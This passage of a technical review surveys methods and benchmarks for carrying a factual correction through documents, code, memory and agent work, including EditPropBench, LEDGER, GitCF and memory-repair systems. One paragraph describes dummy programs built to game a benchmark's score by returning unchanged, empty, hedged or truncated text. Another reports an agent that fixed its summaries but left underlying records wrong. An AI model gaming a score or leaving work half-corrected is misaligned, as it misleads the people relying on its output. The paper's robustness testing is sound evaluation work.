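| How the sentence depends on the fact | Example | Sentences in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| States the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
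| Uses the standard label | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" | 226 |
| Uses looser wording from a small set (implicit) | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
| Has no fixed wording (free-form) | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 |

Models handle the first two types almost perfectly. The hard set consists of the implicit and free-form sentences, plus 19 sentences that the editor should delete. Five systems scored between 0.148 and 0.705 on this set, where 1 means updating every sentence correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and in most of its failures it left the sentence unchanged. It already had the whole manuscript, so better access to the text would not have helped.

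Simple find-and-replace scored 0.750 on a mixed set containing all four types and zero on the hard set, which by design leaves out every sentence that substitution can fix. The 0.750 is more worrying, because an agent that searches only for the number and its standard label could update three quarters of the dependents and seem nearly finished. Language models scored between 0.773 and 0.904 on the mixed set, so their advantage over plain substitution was sometimes very small.

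Asking Opus to write a plan before editing lowered its score on the hard set from 0.705 to 0.555. It got 74 of the 192 free-form updates wrong that it had got right without a plan. Kruthof doesn't settle the cause. The plan may have omitted some sentences, and the model may then have edited only those on its list. If so, an agent that lists the places that depend on the wrong fact before it starts should keep looking for others as it edits.

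Such a score could reward the wrong behaviour, so Kruthof also tested several programs designed to game it. One returned the manuscript unchanged and another returned an empty document. Others rewrote only some of the sentences, added hedging phrases or cut the text short. A program that changed only the sentences directly stating the edited fact scored 0.041, compared with 0.750 for full find-and-replace. None of the programs failed its check, but results on the full benchmark were inconclusive for the program that cut the text short and for one that left three quarters of the required sentences unchanged. Kruthof also loosened one threshold after the judge reported damage in an unchanged manuscript.

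That judge is a language model, and the scores on the hard set depend heavily on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether a sentence now expresses the new fact only if an initial text comparison fails to match the new wording. Of the 325 hard sentences that Opus got right, the text comparison accepted 30 and Sonnet accepted the other 295. Sonnet's verdicts on 30 hard sentences agreed closely with those of an independent human rater (Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The systems that Kruthof rescored also kept the same ranking with a Llama model as judge. The scoring is too strict in giving no credit for 17 sentences that Opus rightly deleted. Counting them would raise Opus's score to about 0.74.

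In the earlier audit, 37.2% of the papers contained claims of this kind (95% confidence interval 30.8% to 44.1%). The papers all date from April 2026, and the audit doesn't measure how often an editor would miss such a claim in a real paper. EditPropBench also leaves out edits that weaken a paper's claims, because a model might reasonably refuse to make them silently. Changing "beats the baseline" to "falls short of the baseline" is close to that kind of edit, so the benchmark is a better guide to whether a model will update a phrase like "nearly nine in ten" than to whether it will update the comparison with the baseline.

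### Recording the links in a graph

Instead of starting each search from nothing, an agent can keep a record of what depends on what, as Chae and colleagues do for stored memories. For long documents, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system of the same name that builds such a record automatically. It divides the document into units, such as sections, paragraphs, figures and equations, and connects them with four kinds of link:

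- references, where one unit names another, as in "Theorem 2"
- dependences, where a reader needs one unit to understand another
- containment, such as a paragraph within a section
- relatedness, where the embeddings of two units' summaries have a similarity above 0.7

A language model finds the references. To find dependences, it checks pairs of units to see whether the later one would be incomplete or ambiguous without the earlier one. Checking every pair would be slow, so it mostly compares units within five to ten places of each other. That still takes about 500 model calls for a 10,000-token document.

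When an edit request arrives, LEDGER finds the unit to be edited and collects every unit linked to it in either direction. It passes the target to the editing model first, followed by units connected by references, dependences, containment and relatedness, in that order. It stops when it reaches a limit, normally 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks for broken references, flags units that may depend on a changed term, and updates the graph. In one example, a user strengthens a theorem in a paper on hotel pricing. The links lead to passages that cite "Theorem 2" by name and to one that calls it "our main theorem", which a search for the number would miss.

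This graph would probably have a gap in the 88.2% example, because the dependence test looks only for units that rely on something earlier in the document, and an abstract comes before the results it summarizes. The abstract's "nearly nine in ten" would therefore get no dependence link to the results. A relatedness link might connect them, but LEDGER ranks those last. The collecting step also goes only one link from the queried fact. If a decision to publish depends on the verdict and the verdict depends on the score, a query about the score won't reach the decision unless the graph also links the two directly.

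Averaged over six models, consistency (roughly, the share of test cases in which cross-references, terminology and document structure were still sound after the edit) rose from 56% with the baseline to 76% with LEDGER. The smallest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, gained the most, going from 53% to 80%. Moving, merging and splitting sections remained difficult, with only 54% consistency.

The 20-point rise is hard to interpret because the baseline modified only the section that the instruction targeted, although it gave the model the whole document. It therefore could not make a correction that required changes in four sections, however well the model understood the document. LEDGER's worked example changes passages in four sections, but a table in the same paper lists every method, including LEDGER, as producing only the targeted section. If LEDGER could edit other sections during the tests and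 the baseline could not, some of the gain came from that ability and not from the graph.

The token counts are also puzzling, because the baseline averaged 1,822 tokens per edit even though it supposedly read whole documents of 5,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested LEDGER with parts removed, which probably gives a better idea of what the graph contributes. The full version reached 76% consistency. Replacing the selected passages with the whole document, while leaving the rest of the system intact, lowered this to 68%, which suggests that selecting passages adds about 8 points. Removing the dependency links and relying on similarity alone lowered consistency to 62%, so the links seem to matter.

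The size of the benchmark is also uncertain. The main text gives 1,900 test cases, but the six scenarios it lists add up to 880. A footnote points to a fuller table in the appendix, which reaches 1,900 by including 780 tests of how the system handles longer documents. But the appendix describes only 200 of those tests (40 editing operations, each repeated at five document lengths), which would make the total 1,320. The other 580 may exist, but the paper doesn't describe them.

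All the documents are synthetic, and a program inserted many of the dependencies from templates such as "as shown in Figure X". A graph can easily record such links. LEDGER's results are therefore good evidence about cross-references but much weaker evidence about paraphrases like those in EditPropBench.

### Files that changed together

Most software projects keep a history of commits, each of which is a saved set of changes. If two files have usually changed in the same commit, a new change to only one of them may be incomplete. Tools can extract co-change rules of the form "when A changes, B changes too" and rank them by two numbers:

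- support = number of commits that changed both A and B
- confidence = support ÷ number of commits that changed A

If 40 commits changed results.csv and 30 of them also changed the README, the rule from results.csv to the README has a support of 30 and a confidence of 75%.

Such rules can reveal links that a map of program references lacks. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites a study of Apache projects in which 91% of the pairs that tended to change together had no static dependency, meaning no link that a tool could read from the code.

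An early tool, Rose, based its suggestions only on past commits that contained every file in the current change, so it made none for an unusual combination of files. TARMAQ relaxed this by using the commits that overlap most with the current change. TAR added indirect rules, so if A has changed with B, and B with C, it also connects A with C.

GitCF, their own method, looks for past commits that resemble the current change and suggests the files that those commits modified. It judges resemblance in two ways. The first compares the sets of modified files and gives more weight to rare ones:

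weight of a file = log(number of all commits ÷ number of commits that changed the file)

A file that every commit touches has a weight of zero, which would be useful for the changelog in the example. The second way compares the words in commit messages and the names in the changed code. GitCF then multiplies the first score by 0.3 and the second by 0.7, and adds the results.

The text helped in a case from HBase, a database project. A developer raised the version of a library called Thrift in the file pom.xml but forgot a rule in hbase-thrift/pom.xml that restricted the version. The main pom.xml changes with many different files, so its history alone is a poor guide to which other files need changing. TAR ranked the forgotten file seventh, while GitCF ranked it second, apparently because words such as "thrift", "bump" and "version" led to similar past commits.

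Kitabayashi and Kobayashi tested the methods on 543 incomplete changes from 17 Apache projects. Their data, like the dataset Ramadhanty and colleagues built, includes only omissions that somebody later repaired. TAR included at least one forgotten file in its first ten suggestions in 32.2% of cases, and in its first 20 in 41.1%. For GitCF, the figures were 40.3% and 48.4%.

The gain is modest, and in about 60% of cases none of the forgotten files appeared in GitCF's top ten suggestions. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi also chose the settings that gave GitCF the best results on the same 543 changes used to test it, which would tend to inflate its score. The 0.3 weighting doesn't explain the gain, though, because a simpler way of combining the two rankings without that weight did slightly better on the top-ten measure, at 41.6%. Every test case was known to be incomplete, but in daily use many changes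 are complete, and GitCF would still suggest files for them.

GitCF's advantage over TAR was greatest in projects with short histories of around 5,000 commits, but a project that an agent has just created might have only three. If the agent saved all its work in one commit, every file would appear to change with every other. For a similar reason, Kitabayashi and Kobayashi exclude commits that change more than 30 files. Co-change rules are therefore probably most useful to an agent working in an established repository, and of little use for correcting a small report it has just written.

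### The conversation behind the artifact

Some dependencies exist only in what the user told the agent. In an example from Kikuta, a user plans a trip that begins on May 14 and asks for a flight two days after the start, hotel check-in three days after, and so on. The agent saves only the resulting dates. When the user moves the start to May 17, the file doesn't show whether the hotel date should move too or was fixed for some other reason. The conversation shows that the hotel date should move, and that a reminder to call the hotel depends on the check-in date and so only indirectly on the start of the trip.

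Kikuta tested six models on 120 revisions like this one, giving them the file, the conversation or both. Qwen3.5-122B made exactly the right changes in 81.7% of cases with only the file, 86.7% with only the conversation, and 90.3% with both. The other five models also did best with both and worst with only the file, though the differences were smaller for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 90.7%, 92.7% and 93.0%. Kikuta had a language model write the conversations and designed them to contain information that the file lacks, so how much the conversation would help in ordinary work is unknown.

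An agent's conversation usually includes a record of its own actions. In the 88.2% example, that record would show the agent copying 0.882 into the dataset card, choosing the phrase "nearly nine in ten" and saving the memory note. If the record is complete, the agent could find all seven dependents by searching it. This search is also the one most likely to reveal that the memory note exists, so there is a good case for doing it first when the record is available. Often it isn't, because the agent has begun a new session or the early part of a long run is no longer in its context.

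### When a search finds too much

Pooling the results of several searches will find more dependents, but also more places that should not change. Kikuta saw a similar trade-off after sampling several attempts at the same revision from each model. Accepting every change from any attempt introduced many unnecessary edits. Accepting only the changes that all attempts shared was worse overall. It discarded correct edits that only some attempts had found, which lowered the share of fully correct files by 13 to 21 percentage points compared with a single attempt.

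*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a faulty search can damage correct work. Its system, RAID, maintains dictionaries of technical codes. Each code consists of reusable parts, so an error in one part's definition affects every entry that contains that part. In reflective edit propagation, an expert corrects an entry, and a language model infers which part the expert had in mind, searches for other entries that contain it, and drafts new descriptions for them. The expert has to approve each step before the system applies it.

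Guo and colleagues tested RAID on a public list of drug names, using 240 simulated corrections. Of these, 160 should have spread to other entries, and the rest only changed the wording. RAID misjudged one of the 160 and ran a search for each of the other 159. The searches found every entry needed, and 153 of them retrieved nothing else. The other six also retrieved a total of 139 wrong entries.

The main cause was that some drug names contain others. A correction to tretinoin also retrieved entries for isotretinoin, and a correction to rutin retrieved ibrutinib, zanubrutinib and acalabrutinib. Guo and colleagues attribute all 139 errors to such overlaps, but that can't be quite right, because one of the six corrections, to dextroamphetamine, retrieved lisdexamfetamine, which doesn't contain that name.

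Five of the six corrections then led to 115 false revisions, in which the model rewrote descriptions that were already correct. RAID has a later step that decides whether each retrieved entry needs a change, but it prevented every false revision for only one of the six searches. The test had no expert to reject the drafts. In real use an expert would see them first, but the four experts who tried the system said that checking proposals one by one took a lot of time.

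Matching whole names would prevent many of these errors. An agent searching for "88.2" can likewise match the whole number, so that it doesn't also find 188.2 or 88.25. It still has to read the rest of the row to rule out the other system's 88.2%, which is correct.

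## Deciding which dependents need repair, and in what order

Some of the places a search finds will still be right after the correction. Suppose the project in the 88.2% example also claimed a score "above 75%". Both this claim and "beats the baseline" depend on the score, but only "beats the baseline" becomes false when the score is corrected to 80.0%.

### Three sets of descendants

Chae and colleagues built their study of agent memory around this distinction. They call a stored conclusion a descendant of a source fact if it depends on that fact directly or through other conclusions. When someone corrects fact u at time t, they distinguish three sets:

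- structural descendants: S(u, t) = {v : a path of dependences leads from u to v}
- update-sensitive descendants: {v in S(u, t) : F(v, before) ≠ F(v, after)}
- stale stored descendants: {v in S(u, t) : y(v) ≠ F(v, after)}

F is the right answer for v, given the source facts just before or just after the correction. y(v) is the answer already in memory. "Above 75%" belongs only to the first set, and "beats the baseline" belongs to all three.

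The second and third sets differ when the agent's original conclusion was wrong. In one test, a project counted as ready to launch if at least two of four conditions held. Two did, but the model, GPT-5.6-luna, stored "no". A later correction made a third condition true. The right answer was "yes" both before and after the correction, so the conclusion was not update-sensitive, but the stored "no" still needed repair. "Stale" is therefore broader here than elsewhere, since it includes answers that were wrong from the start.

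The experiment with the supply-chain assistant had 50 episodes. Each episode had 24 source facts about invented companies, ports and warehouses, and six of these facts were wrong at first. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions by fixed rules and stored its answers. Six answers each depended on four source facts, and later answers combined earlier ones in chains up to five levels deep.

Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 90.7% when a stale conclusion stayed in memory. When Chae and colleagues replaced the stale conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length, accuracy was 99.1%, so the drop came from the outdated content, not from the extra item.

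Most descendants needed no repair. Across the tests with DeepSeek-flash as the assistant, 682 of the 2,630 pairs of a corrected fact and a structural descendant (26%) had a stale descendant.

### Why half the links can be enough

An agent can't always tell in advance which descendants of a corrected fact are stale, so Chae and colleagues had it follow recorded links from the fact and re-derive every conclusion those links led to. A language model had recorded the links by listing the memories that supported each new conclusion. The links reached 68% of structural descendants at one level of reasoning and only about half at five levels, but they reached 95% to 100% of the stale descendants at every depth.

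Suppose the rule is "A or B", both are true, and the agent stores the answer "yes". The agent could have recorded only the link from B to the answer and lost nothing. If A turns out to be false, B still makes the answer "yes". If B later turns out to be false too, the agent follows the link to the answer, re-derives it from the current values of A and B, and gets "no".

Chae and colleagues call such a set of inputs a certificate. The values of those inputs settle the conclusion, whatever the values of the other inputs. When A and B are both true, either one alone is a certificate for "A or B".

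An agent can miss dependencies if it tests inputs one at a time and records a link only when changing that input would change the answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" if A or B is true, and both are true. Changing either one alone leaves the answer at "yes", so the agent records no links and never revisits the conclusion, even after both inputs have become false.

The same thing happens with the rule "at least two of four". In the next table, A, B and C are true, D is false, and the agent has stored "yes". Then B turns out to be false, and later C does too. The right answer stays "yes" after the first correction and becomes "no" after the second.

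| Links recorded | Inputs linked at first | After B becomes false | After C becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | A, B, C, D | Rechecked, stays "yes" | Rechecked, becomes "no" |
| Inputs that agree with the answer | A, B, C | Rechecked, stays "yes" | Rechecked, becomes "no" |
| A certificate | A, B | Rechecked, stays "yes", new links to A and C | Rechecked, becomes "no" |
| One-at-a-time test | None | Not rechecked, "yes" is right | Not rechecked, "yes" is wrong |
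| A random pair | A, D | Not rechecked, "yes" is right | Not rechecked, "yes" is wrong |

The certificate and the random pair both contain two links, so the number of links doesn't explain the difference. Chae and colleagues tested this by building random graphs in which each conclusion kept the same number of correct and incorrect links as in the model's graph, and only the choice of inputs changed. Where a cell in the next table has two figures, the first is for GPT-5.6-luna as the assistant and the second for DeepSeek-flash.

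| Links recorded | Links per conclusion | Stale conclusions reached | Re-derivations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3.40 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Inputs listed by a model | 2.95 / 2.98 | 98% / 100% | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Inputs that agree with the answer | 2.32 / 2.33 | 97% / 100% | 5.7 / 5.8 |
| One-at-a-time test | 1.44 / 1.45 | 83% / 85% | 3.3 |
| Random, matched to the model's list | 2.95 / 2.98 | 66% / 68% | 6.2 / 6.3 |

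When asked what supports an answer, a model mostly lists inputs that point towards it, and these nearly always include a certificate. In runs where the assistant made the repairs as it went, the model's links contained a certificate for more than 99.8% of correctly computed conclusions, compared with about 62% for random links. A second model recorded 78% of the true links instead of 69%, but the extra links did not help it reach more stale conclusions and caused almost one extra re-derivation per episode.

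Keeping records by having DeepSeek-flash list the supporting memories took about 102,000 tokens per episode and saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair. The questions were very short, though, and the result could be different where each re-derivation takes a lot of computation.

In the 88.2% example, the claim "above 75%" survives the correction. It needs at least 376 correct answers out of 500, and 400 are genuinely correct, so it has a certificate that contains none of the 41 blanks. "Beats the baseline" needs at least 421 correct answers. Any 421 rows marked correct must include at least 21 blanks, so the correction invalidates every certificate for that claim. A certificate for the score itself must include all 500 rows, because changing any row changes the score. Certificates can therefore save work on verdicts and thresholds, but an agent must always update the score and its copies.

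This idea is much older than language models. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, store the justifications for each belief, so that when an assumption is withdrawn the system can find the beliefs that have lost their support. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with alternative sets of assumptions, any one of which is enough to support it. The theory of belief revision also distinguishes removing a belief from asserting its opposite, which an agent could easily confuse. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) uses the term "contraction" for removing a belief without asserting its opposite. An agent that has found the scoring fault but not yet rescored the answers should likewise withdraw the 88.2% figure and not claim another.

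### Where the guarantee stops

Chae and colleagues prove that selective repair leaves every stored conclusion consistent with the current source facts if four conditions hold:

- The dependences and the rule behind each conclusion don't change.
- The agent computes each conclusion correctly from the inputs it has stored.
- The recorded links for each conclusion contain a certificate.
- After each correction, the agent invalidates everything the links reach and re-derives it in order from the current values of all its inputs, including those it never linked. It then records a new certificate.

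The result holds for corrections in any order, including several at once. It guarantees only consistency with the sources, so a conclusion can remain false until someone has corrected every wrong source behind it.

Free-form summaries make the third condition hard to meet, because each claim needs its own certificate. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested this on a network of facts that a Claude model had built from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from papers that were later retracted. For each item it created, the model had to write a receipt listing alternative sets of source statements, each supposedly sufficient on its own to support the item. An item survives a retraction if at least one of its sets contains no retracted statement.

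To audit the receipts, Choudhary removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Receipts for narrow claims that two names refer to the same thing matched the audit 68% of the time. Receipts for summaries matched 33% of the time, and in every error, a summary was kept after losing its support. This audit covered only seven summaries, but in ten further random retractions, 41% of 109 summary receipts had the same error.

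The fault was mainly in the format. The model had listed support for individual sentences, but the system treated each sentence's support as support for the whole summary. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% for the retraction and 88% for a second kind of deletion. The system could then delete only the unsupported sentences and keep 33 of 35 affected summaries. But the sentences in the summaries also shrank from an average of 16 words to 7. And the audit tests whether the model would still make a claim, which it might do from general knowledge even if no remaining source supports it.

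The fourth condition fails when inputs are missing. When Chae and colleagues made the memory search omit each required input with 25% probability, the model's links reached only 80% of stale conclusions. Even with complete links, the assistant made about 1.5 errors per episode in its final answers, because it had to guess when it re-derived a conclusion without all its inputs.

Dependencies can also change after the agent has recorded them. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored list of "important contacts", defined as people with a minimum number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The agent can cite the calendar entries it used to build the list, but not meetings that haven't been scheduled yet. In tests on simulated personal records, links built from such citations missed 16.9% of the items that changed after revisions to the records. They missed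 32.4% after the person changed some of the definitions, mostly because of later changes to the records rather than the new definitions.

A coarser link, from the contact list to the whole calendar, almost never missed a change. But it also triggered a recheck of over 99% of the unchanged items, which is nearly the same as refreshing everything.

Chains of lookups are a milder case. Suppose an agent stores the birthplace of a company's chief executive, then learns that it had the wrong chief executive. The next lookup concerns a different person, so the fixed-dependence condition fails. Chae and colleagues tested such chains from a public benchmark. Between 94% and 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed, so there was little redundancy to exploit. Accuracy with the model's links was still within 0.02 of accuracy with perfect links.

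### Rebuilding from the source outward

Once the agent knows what to rebuild, it should work in topological order, in which each item comes after everything it depends on. Suppose that the README row in the 88.2% example takes its number from metrics.json. An agent that fixes the README first may simply copy 0.882 into it again. A safe order would be:

1. results.csv
2. metrics.json and the chart
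3. the dataset card, the README row and the abstract
4. the conclusion
5. the memory note

Build tools such as Make have long followed declared dependencies and rebuilt only the files whose inputs have changed. Some also stop early when a rebuilt file is identical to the old one, without rebuilding the files that depend on it. In Chae and colleagues' tests, stopping early in this way reduced re-derivations from 10.8 to 6.8 per episode with almost no loss of accuracy, though it needed a complete set of dependency links.

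Databases use a similar technique, incremental view maintenance, to keep the stored result of a query up to date. Sometimes they can do this using only the change. If 41 of the rows in a stored count of 441 turn out to be wrong, the database can subtract 41 without reading the other rows. Another method, published by Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian in 1993, deletes everything that might depend on a removed record, then restores whatever the remaining records still support.

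Text written by a language model can't be corrected by an operation like subtracting 41. *MemForest* (2026) makes this point about agent memory and limits the work by arranging summaries in a tree, so that a new fact requires rewriting only the summaries between it and the top.

*Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists the assumptions behind most of the classical methods: a program's output depends only on its input, the exact changes are known, and two outputs can be tested for equality. The first assumption failed badly in Choudhary's experiments. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts had no summary in common and differed in 29,475 items, almost five times the 6,248 that differed when the retracted papers were left out. An early stop would help little with such summaries, because the rewritten text would nearly always differ from the old even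 when its meaning had not changed.

To work outward from the source of an error, an agent also has to find that source. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traced 394 wrong answers by a small model with a memory of text and images. In 62% of them, the error began before the answering stage, when the model wrote, updated or retrieved a record. The system has the model check its own answers without an answer key, so it is one of the few systems covered here that don't depend on someone else reporting an error. The model works backward from the answer through the retrieved records and their earlier versions to the original conversation, then repairs the stage where the needed fact went missing. The system accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory.

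### Repair systems for agents

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, put withdrawal first. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool, their system repairs stored memory in four steps:

1. It takes the wrong item and everything derived from it out of use.
2. It decides whether to remove, recompute or regenerate each derived item.
3. It selects the set of repairs with the highest total value − λ × total cost, where λ sets how much cost matters. It can't select an item without also selecting the affected items needed to rebuild it.
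4. It rebuilds the selected items in topological order and returns them to use if they pass validation. Failed items stay withdrawn, along with anything that needs them.

For corrections in ToolBench, a collection of tool-use records, the system's selective repairs returned 45.1% of the repairable items to use, compared with 48.8% when every repair was attempted, at 43% lower cost. More than half of the repairable items stayed withdrawn either way, which is safer than using wrong information but leaves the agent with less to work from. Skipping the initial withdrawal would have almost halved the repair time, but every affected item would have stayed in use until the repair was complete.

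No stale item remained in use after any of these repairs. The design guarantees this when the record of links is complete, so testing with missing links is more informative. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. These figures include items that were still correct, so the share of wrong items left in use might be lower.

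*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a user changes an instruction while the agent is still working. The system records what each step read, and treats a step as valid only if what it read, the decisions that led to it and the earlier steps it relied on are all unchanged. If the user changes the budget, a step that never read the budget can remain valid. The system stops affected steps that are running, doesn't start those that are waiting, and repeats finished ones if the revised task still needs them. It keeps unaffected work and checks it again before releasing the result, in case the user has made another change.

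In a ten-step test application, REVISE needed an average of 4.4 model calls after a revision, compared with 7.8 for repeating everything from the first conflict onward and 10 for a full restart. All 15,939 test runs produced the same result as a restart with the latest instructions, though 15,000 of them came from a single load test. Matching a restart shows that the work was up to date, but it could still be incorrect.

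It is less clear how often selective repair would help in practice. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users had sent while a coding agent was working. Twenty were revisions, and only six of those seemed to leave an independent branch of work untouched.

REVISE handles gaps in its records more cautiously than MEMOREPAIR. When a record of what a step read is known to be missing, REVISE repeats more of the work, up to a full restart. It repeated 50% of the work with complete records, 81.7% with half of them, and 100% with none. This protects against known gaps, but REVISE could still miss a stale result if it wrongly treats a link as complete.

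The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed task and a list of the faulty memories that led to the failure. It keeps a step if at least one source the step cites is unaffected, and repeats only the affected steps that matter to the final answer. It doesn't check whether the unaffected source supports the whole step, so it would keep a plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if that source supports only the destination.

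In 150 cases with planted errors, this method corrected 85.3% of the answers, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But when Wang and colleagues asked the same question in a fresh run with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected answers were wrong again, compared with 12.1% when the language model had judged what to repair. Repeating nearly every step lowered the figure to 7.1% but raised the average number of model calls from 5.7 to 24. A correct answer immediately after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repaired memory is sound.

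Chae and colleagues adapted the main decision rule of each of the three systems to their own test. When the links were complete, MEMOREPAIR and REVISE both re-derived every structural descendant, about 10.8 conclusions per episode, while certificates re-derived fewer than 5 with nearly the same accuracy. The one-good-source rule repaired nothing, because every conclusion combined several inputs and at least one was always unaffected. That rule suits evidence in which any one source is enough, and Wang and colleagues did not design it for conclusions that need several inputs together.

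Choosing the right items also achieves little if the agent then rebuilds them incorrectly. Xu and colleagues separate the two with a formula:

share of changed items answered correctly = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here m is the share of changed items that the memory failed to flag, r is the share of flagged items that it answered correctly after re-deriving them, and a is the share of the unflagged items that it answered correctly anyway. After a change of definitions, a memory that flagged nothing correctly answered 7.5% of the changed items that depended on definitions. A memory that flagged nearly all of them answered only 6.7% correctly, because the small model it used, Qwen3.5-9B, usually re-derived the new value wrongly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly re-derived 50.0% of such items from a selection of the records, and 91.8% when it could read every relevant record.

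## Choosing between patching, rewriting and regenerating

### At the source or in the copy

Once an agent knows which places are stale, it has to decide where to make the first edit. Suppose that in the 88.2% example it opens metrics.json and replaces 0.882 with 0.800. The file is now right, but the script that produces it still reads results.csv, where 41 blanks count as correct, so the next run will bring back 0.882. If the agent instead re-marks the 41 rows and stops there, the source is right but the other seven places still contain the error. The README, for example, will show 88.2% until somebody edits it.

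The source of truth can itself be generated by something else. A scoring program put the wrong marks in results.csv, and rerunning it on the same answers will produce the same wrong marks. The agent should therefore start by fixing the earliest faulty artifact that anyone is likely to run again, which here is the scoring program.

Some systems overwrite a corrected copy automatically. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) describes GitOps, a way of managing servers in which a Git repository holds the intended settings and a controller program keeps making the running system match them. A fix applied only to the running system lasts until the controller next compares the two. An agent can also cut a copy off from its source, for example by typing a constant over a spreadsheet formula, so that later corrections to the source no longer reach that cell.

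A small test suggests that agents often correct a summary but leave the underlying record wrong. Mostly Serious' *When AI Fixes the Summary but Leaves the System Wrong* tested GPT-5.4 in Codex on the support tickets, billing records and work orders of a simulated company, with more accurate information arriving partway through. In 32 of 36 runs, at least one record was still wrong at the end, often after the agent had improved its summary. In a further comparison, seven of nine runs failed with a general instruction to check and fix affected fields, and all nine failed without one. Mostly Serious is a consultancy that sells the design of such workflows, and its main test used only two scenarios. Billing and account reviews accounted for 28 of the 32 failed runs, so a few difficult fields may have caused the failures.

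### Three ways to make the edit

Patching changes specific parts of an existing artifact and leaves the rest alone. In rewriting, the model produces the whole artifact again, starting from the old version. Regenerating builds the artifact again from its source, usually by running a script, without consulting the old version.

| | Patch | Rewrite | Regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may miss | Any place the agent hasn't found | Stale passages that the model copies unchanged | Everything the script doesn't produce |
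| What it may damage | A similar passage, if the patch lands in the wrong place | Anything in the artifact | Changes somebody made by hand to the old output |
| What it costs | Little per edit, but the agent must find each place | Output as long as the artifact | One run of the script, or a full draft if a model does the work |
| When it fits | A few known places in a long artifact | A short passage that mostly depends on the wrong fact | Any file with a working script behind it |

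### Patches that land in the wrong place

A patch usually identifies its target by quoting some existing text, called an anchor. According to *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), the patch fails if the anchor matches nothing or several places. The README in the example contains "88.2%" twice, so the anchor needs to include the method's name as well as the number.

In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, Andrejev (2026) used a program that chose the first match when a patch matched several places, and acknowledges that this can silently edit the wrong one. If the other system's row comes first in the README, the same rule would change a correct result and leave the wrong one in place.

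Davineni measured how often model-written diffs fail to apply or change the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five diffs for each of 83 configuration file changes, each of which set one known value. A strict program accepted only 2.7% of the 415 diffs, mostly because the line numbers were wrong even where the content was right. A program that ignored line numbers and required a unique match applied 67.5%, all correctly. GNU patch applied 96.4% when set to tolerate mismatches, but 14.0% of all the diffs then changed the wrong thing without an error message. For example, an edit raising a processor setting from 100m to 200m could change a neighbouring service whose lines looked identical. For an unattended agent, a refusal is better than a misplaced edit because it shows that the change still needs to be made.

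Davineni proposes a safer method in which the model supplies only the name of the setting and its new value. An ordinary program then finds the exact characters to replace, or refuses if it can't. The edits were correct in all 415 runs, but the program was given the right setting and value each time, so the runs didn't test whether an agent would choose them correctly. About 80 of the 83 changes were also in a single file. YAML, the format of these files, lets one line reuse a value defined on another. In a separate test of refusals, the program edited the wrong line in such cases, which was the only kind of mistake it made.

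The same principle applies to the 88.2% example. The dataset card has a named field for the score, so the agent can set that field by name instead of searching for 0.882. It can also find the README row by the method's name.

A file may also change after an agent reads it but before the agent saves a patch. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns each instruction into a contract that covers one version of the document and limits what the agent may change. The system saves only the exact text it previewed. In 144 test runs on LaTeX documents, none of the planted faults reached the saved files. Chen and colleagues add that this does not establish that an edit is factually correct.

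### What rewriting gains and what it damages

Rewriting needs no anchor, and it is often the most accurate method in a single attempt. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai et al., 2026) gave models a code file and a snippet showing the wanted change, and asked for the merged result. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 56.0% of the time when it wrote a diff, 74.9% when it wrote search-and-replace instructions, and 91.6% when it wrote out the whole file. The average times were 14, 28 and 109 seconds respectively. The study had discarded cases that models mostly failed when rewriting whole files, which favours rewriting, but these were only 2.4% of the cases and can't explain a gap of almost 17 points. A small model trained only for this task reached 93.8% in 1.45 seconds, so the delay is partly avoidable.

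Other comparisons had mixed results. Andrejev found a larger advantage for whole files, with patches competitive only on short, local changes, but the models were tiny by current standards (the larger had half a billion parameters). *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) tested models on repairing software to run on a different type of processor. Most produced more working builds by rewriting files, but for moves in one direction between processor types, GPT-5 produced working builds in 40% of cases with patches and 29.52% with rewriting.

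Patches do better when the agent can test the result and try again. *Solvita* (2026) describes an agent that writes solutions to programming contest problems and can repair each one over up to eight rounds. With GPT-5.4, it solved 82.42% of one set of problems by patching its draft and 75.76% by writing a new solution each time. Patching also used far fewer tokens. A failed anchor does little harm here because the agent finds out at once. An agent correcting its own project can usually test and retry too, so the single-attempt results probably understate how well patches would work for it.

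The main danger of rewriting is damage to text that was already right. When Davineni asked for whole files, Gemini 3.7 Flash got only 2.4% of the changes right and altered something unrelated in the other 97.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 got 97.6% right. Its ten failures were on six tasks that it completed correctly in other attempts, so one successful rewrite does not guarantee that the next will be clean. Each rewrite also took about 9,300 tokens of output, compared with 50 to 150 for naming a setting and its value. In an early run, a limit of 4,000 output tokens cut the rewritten files short, and Sonnet's score appeared to be 2.4%. An agent with a similar limit could lose the end of a long document.

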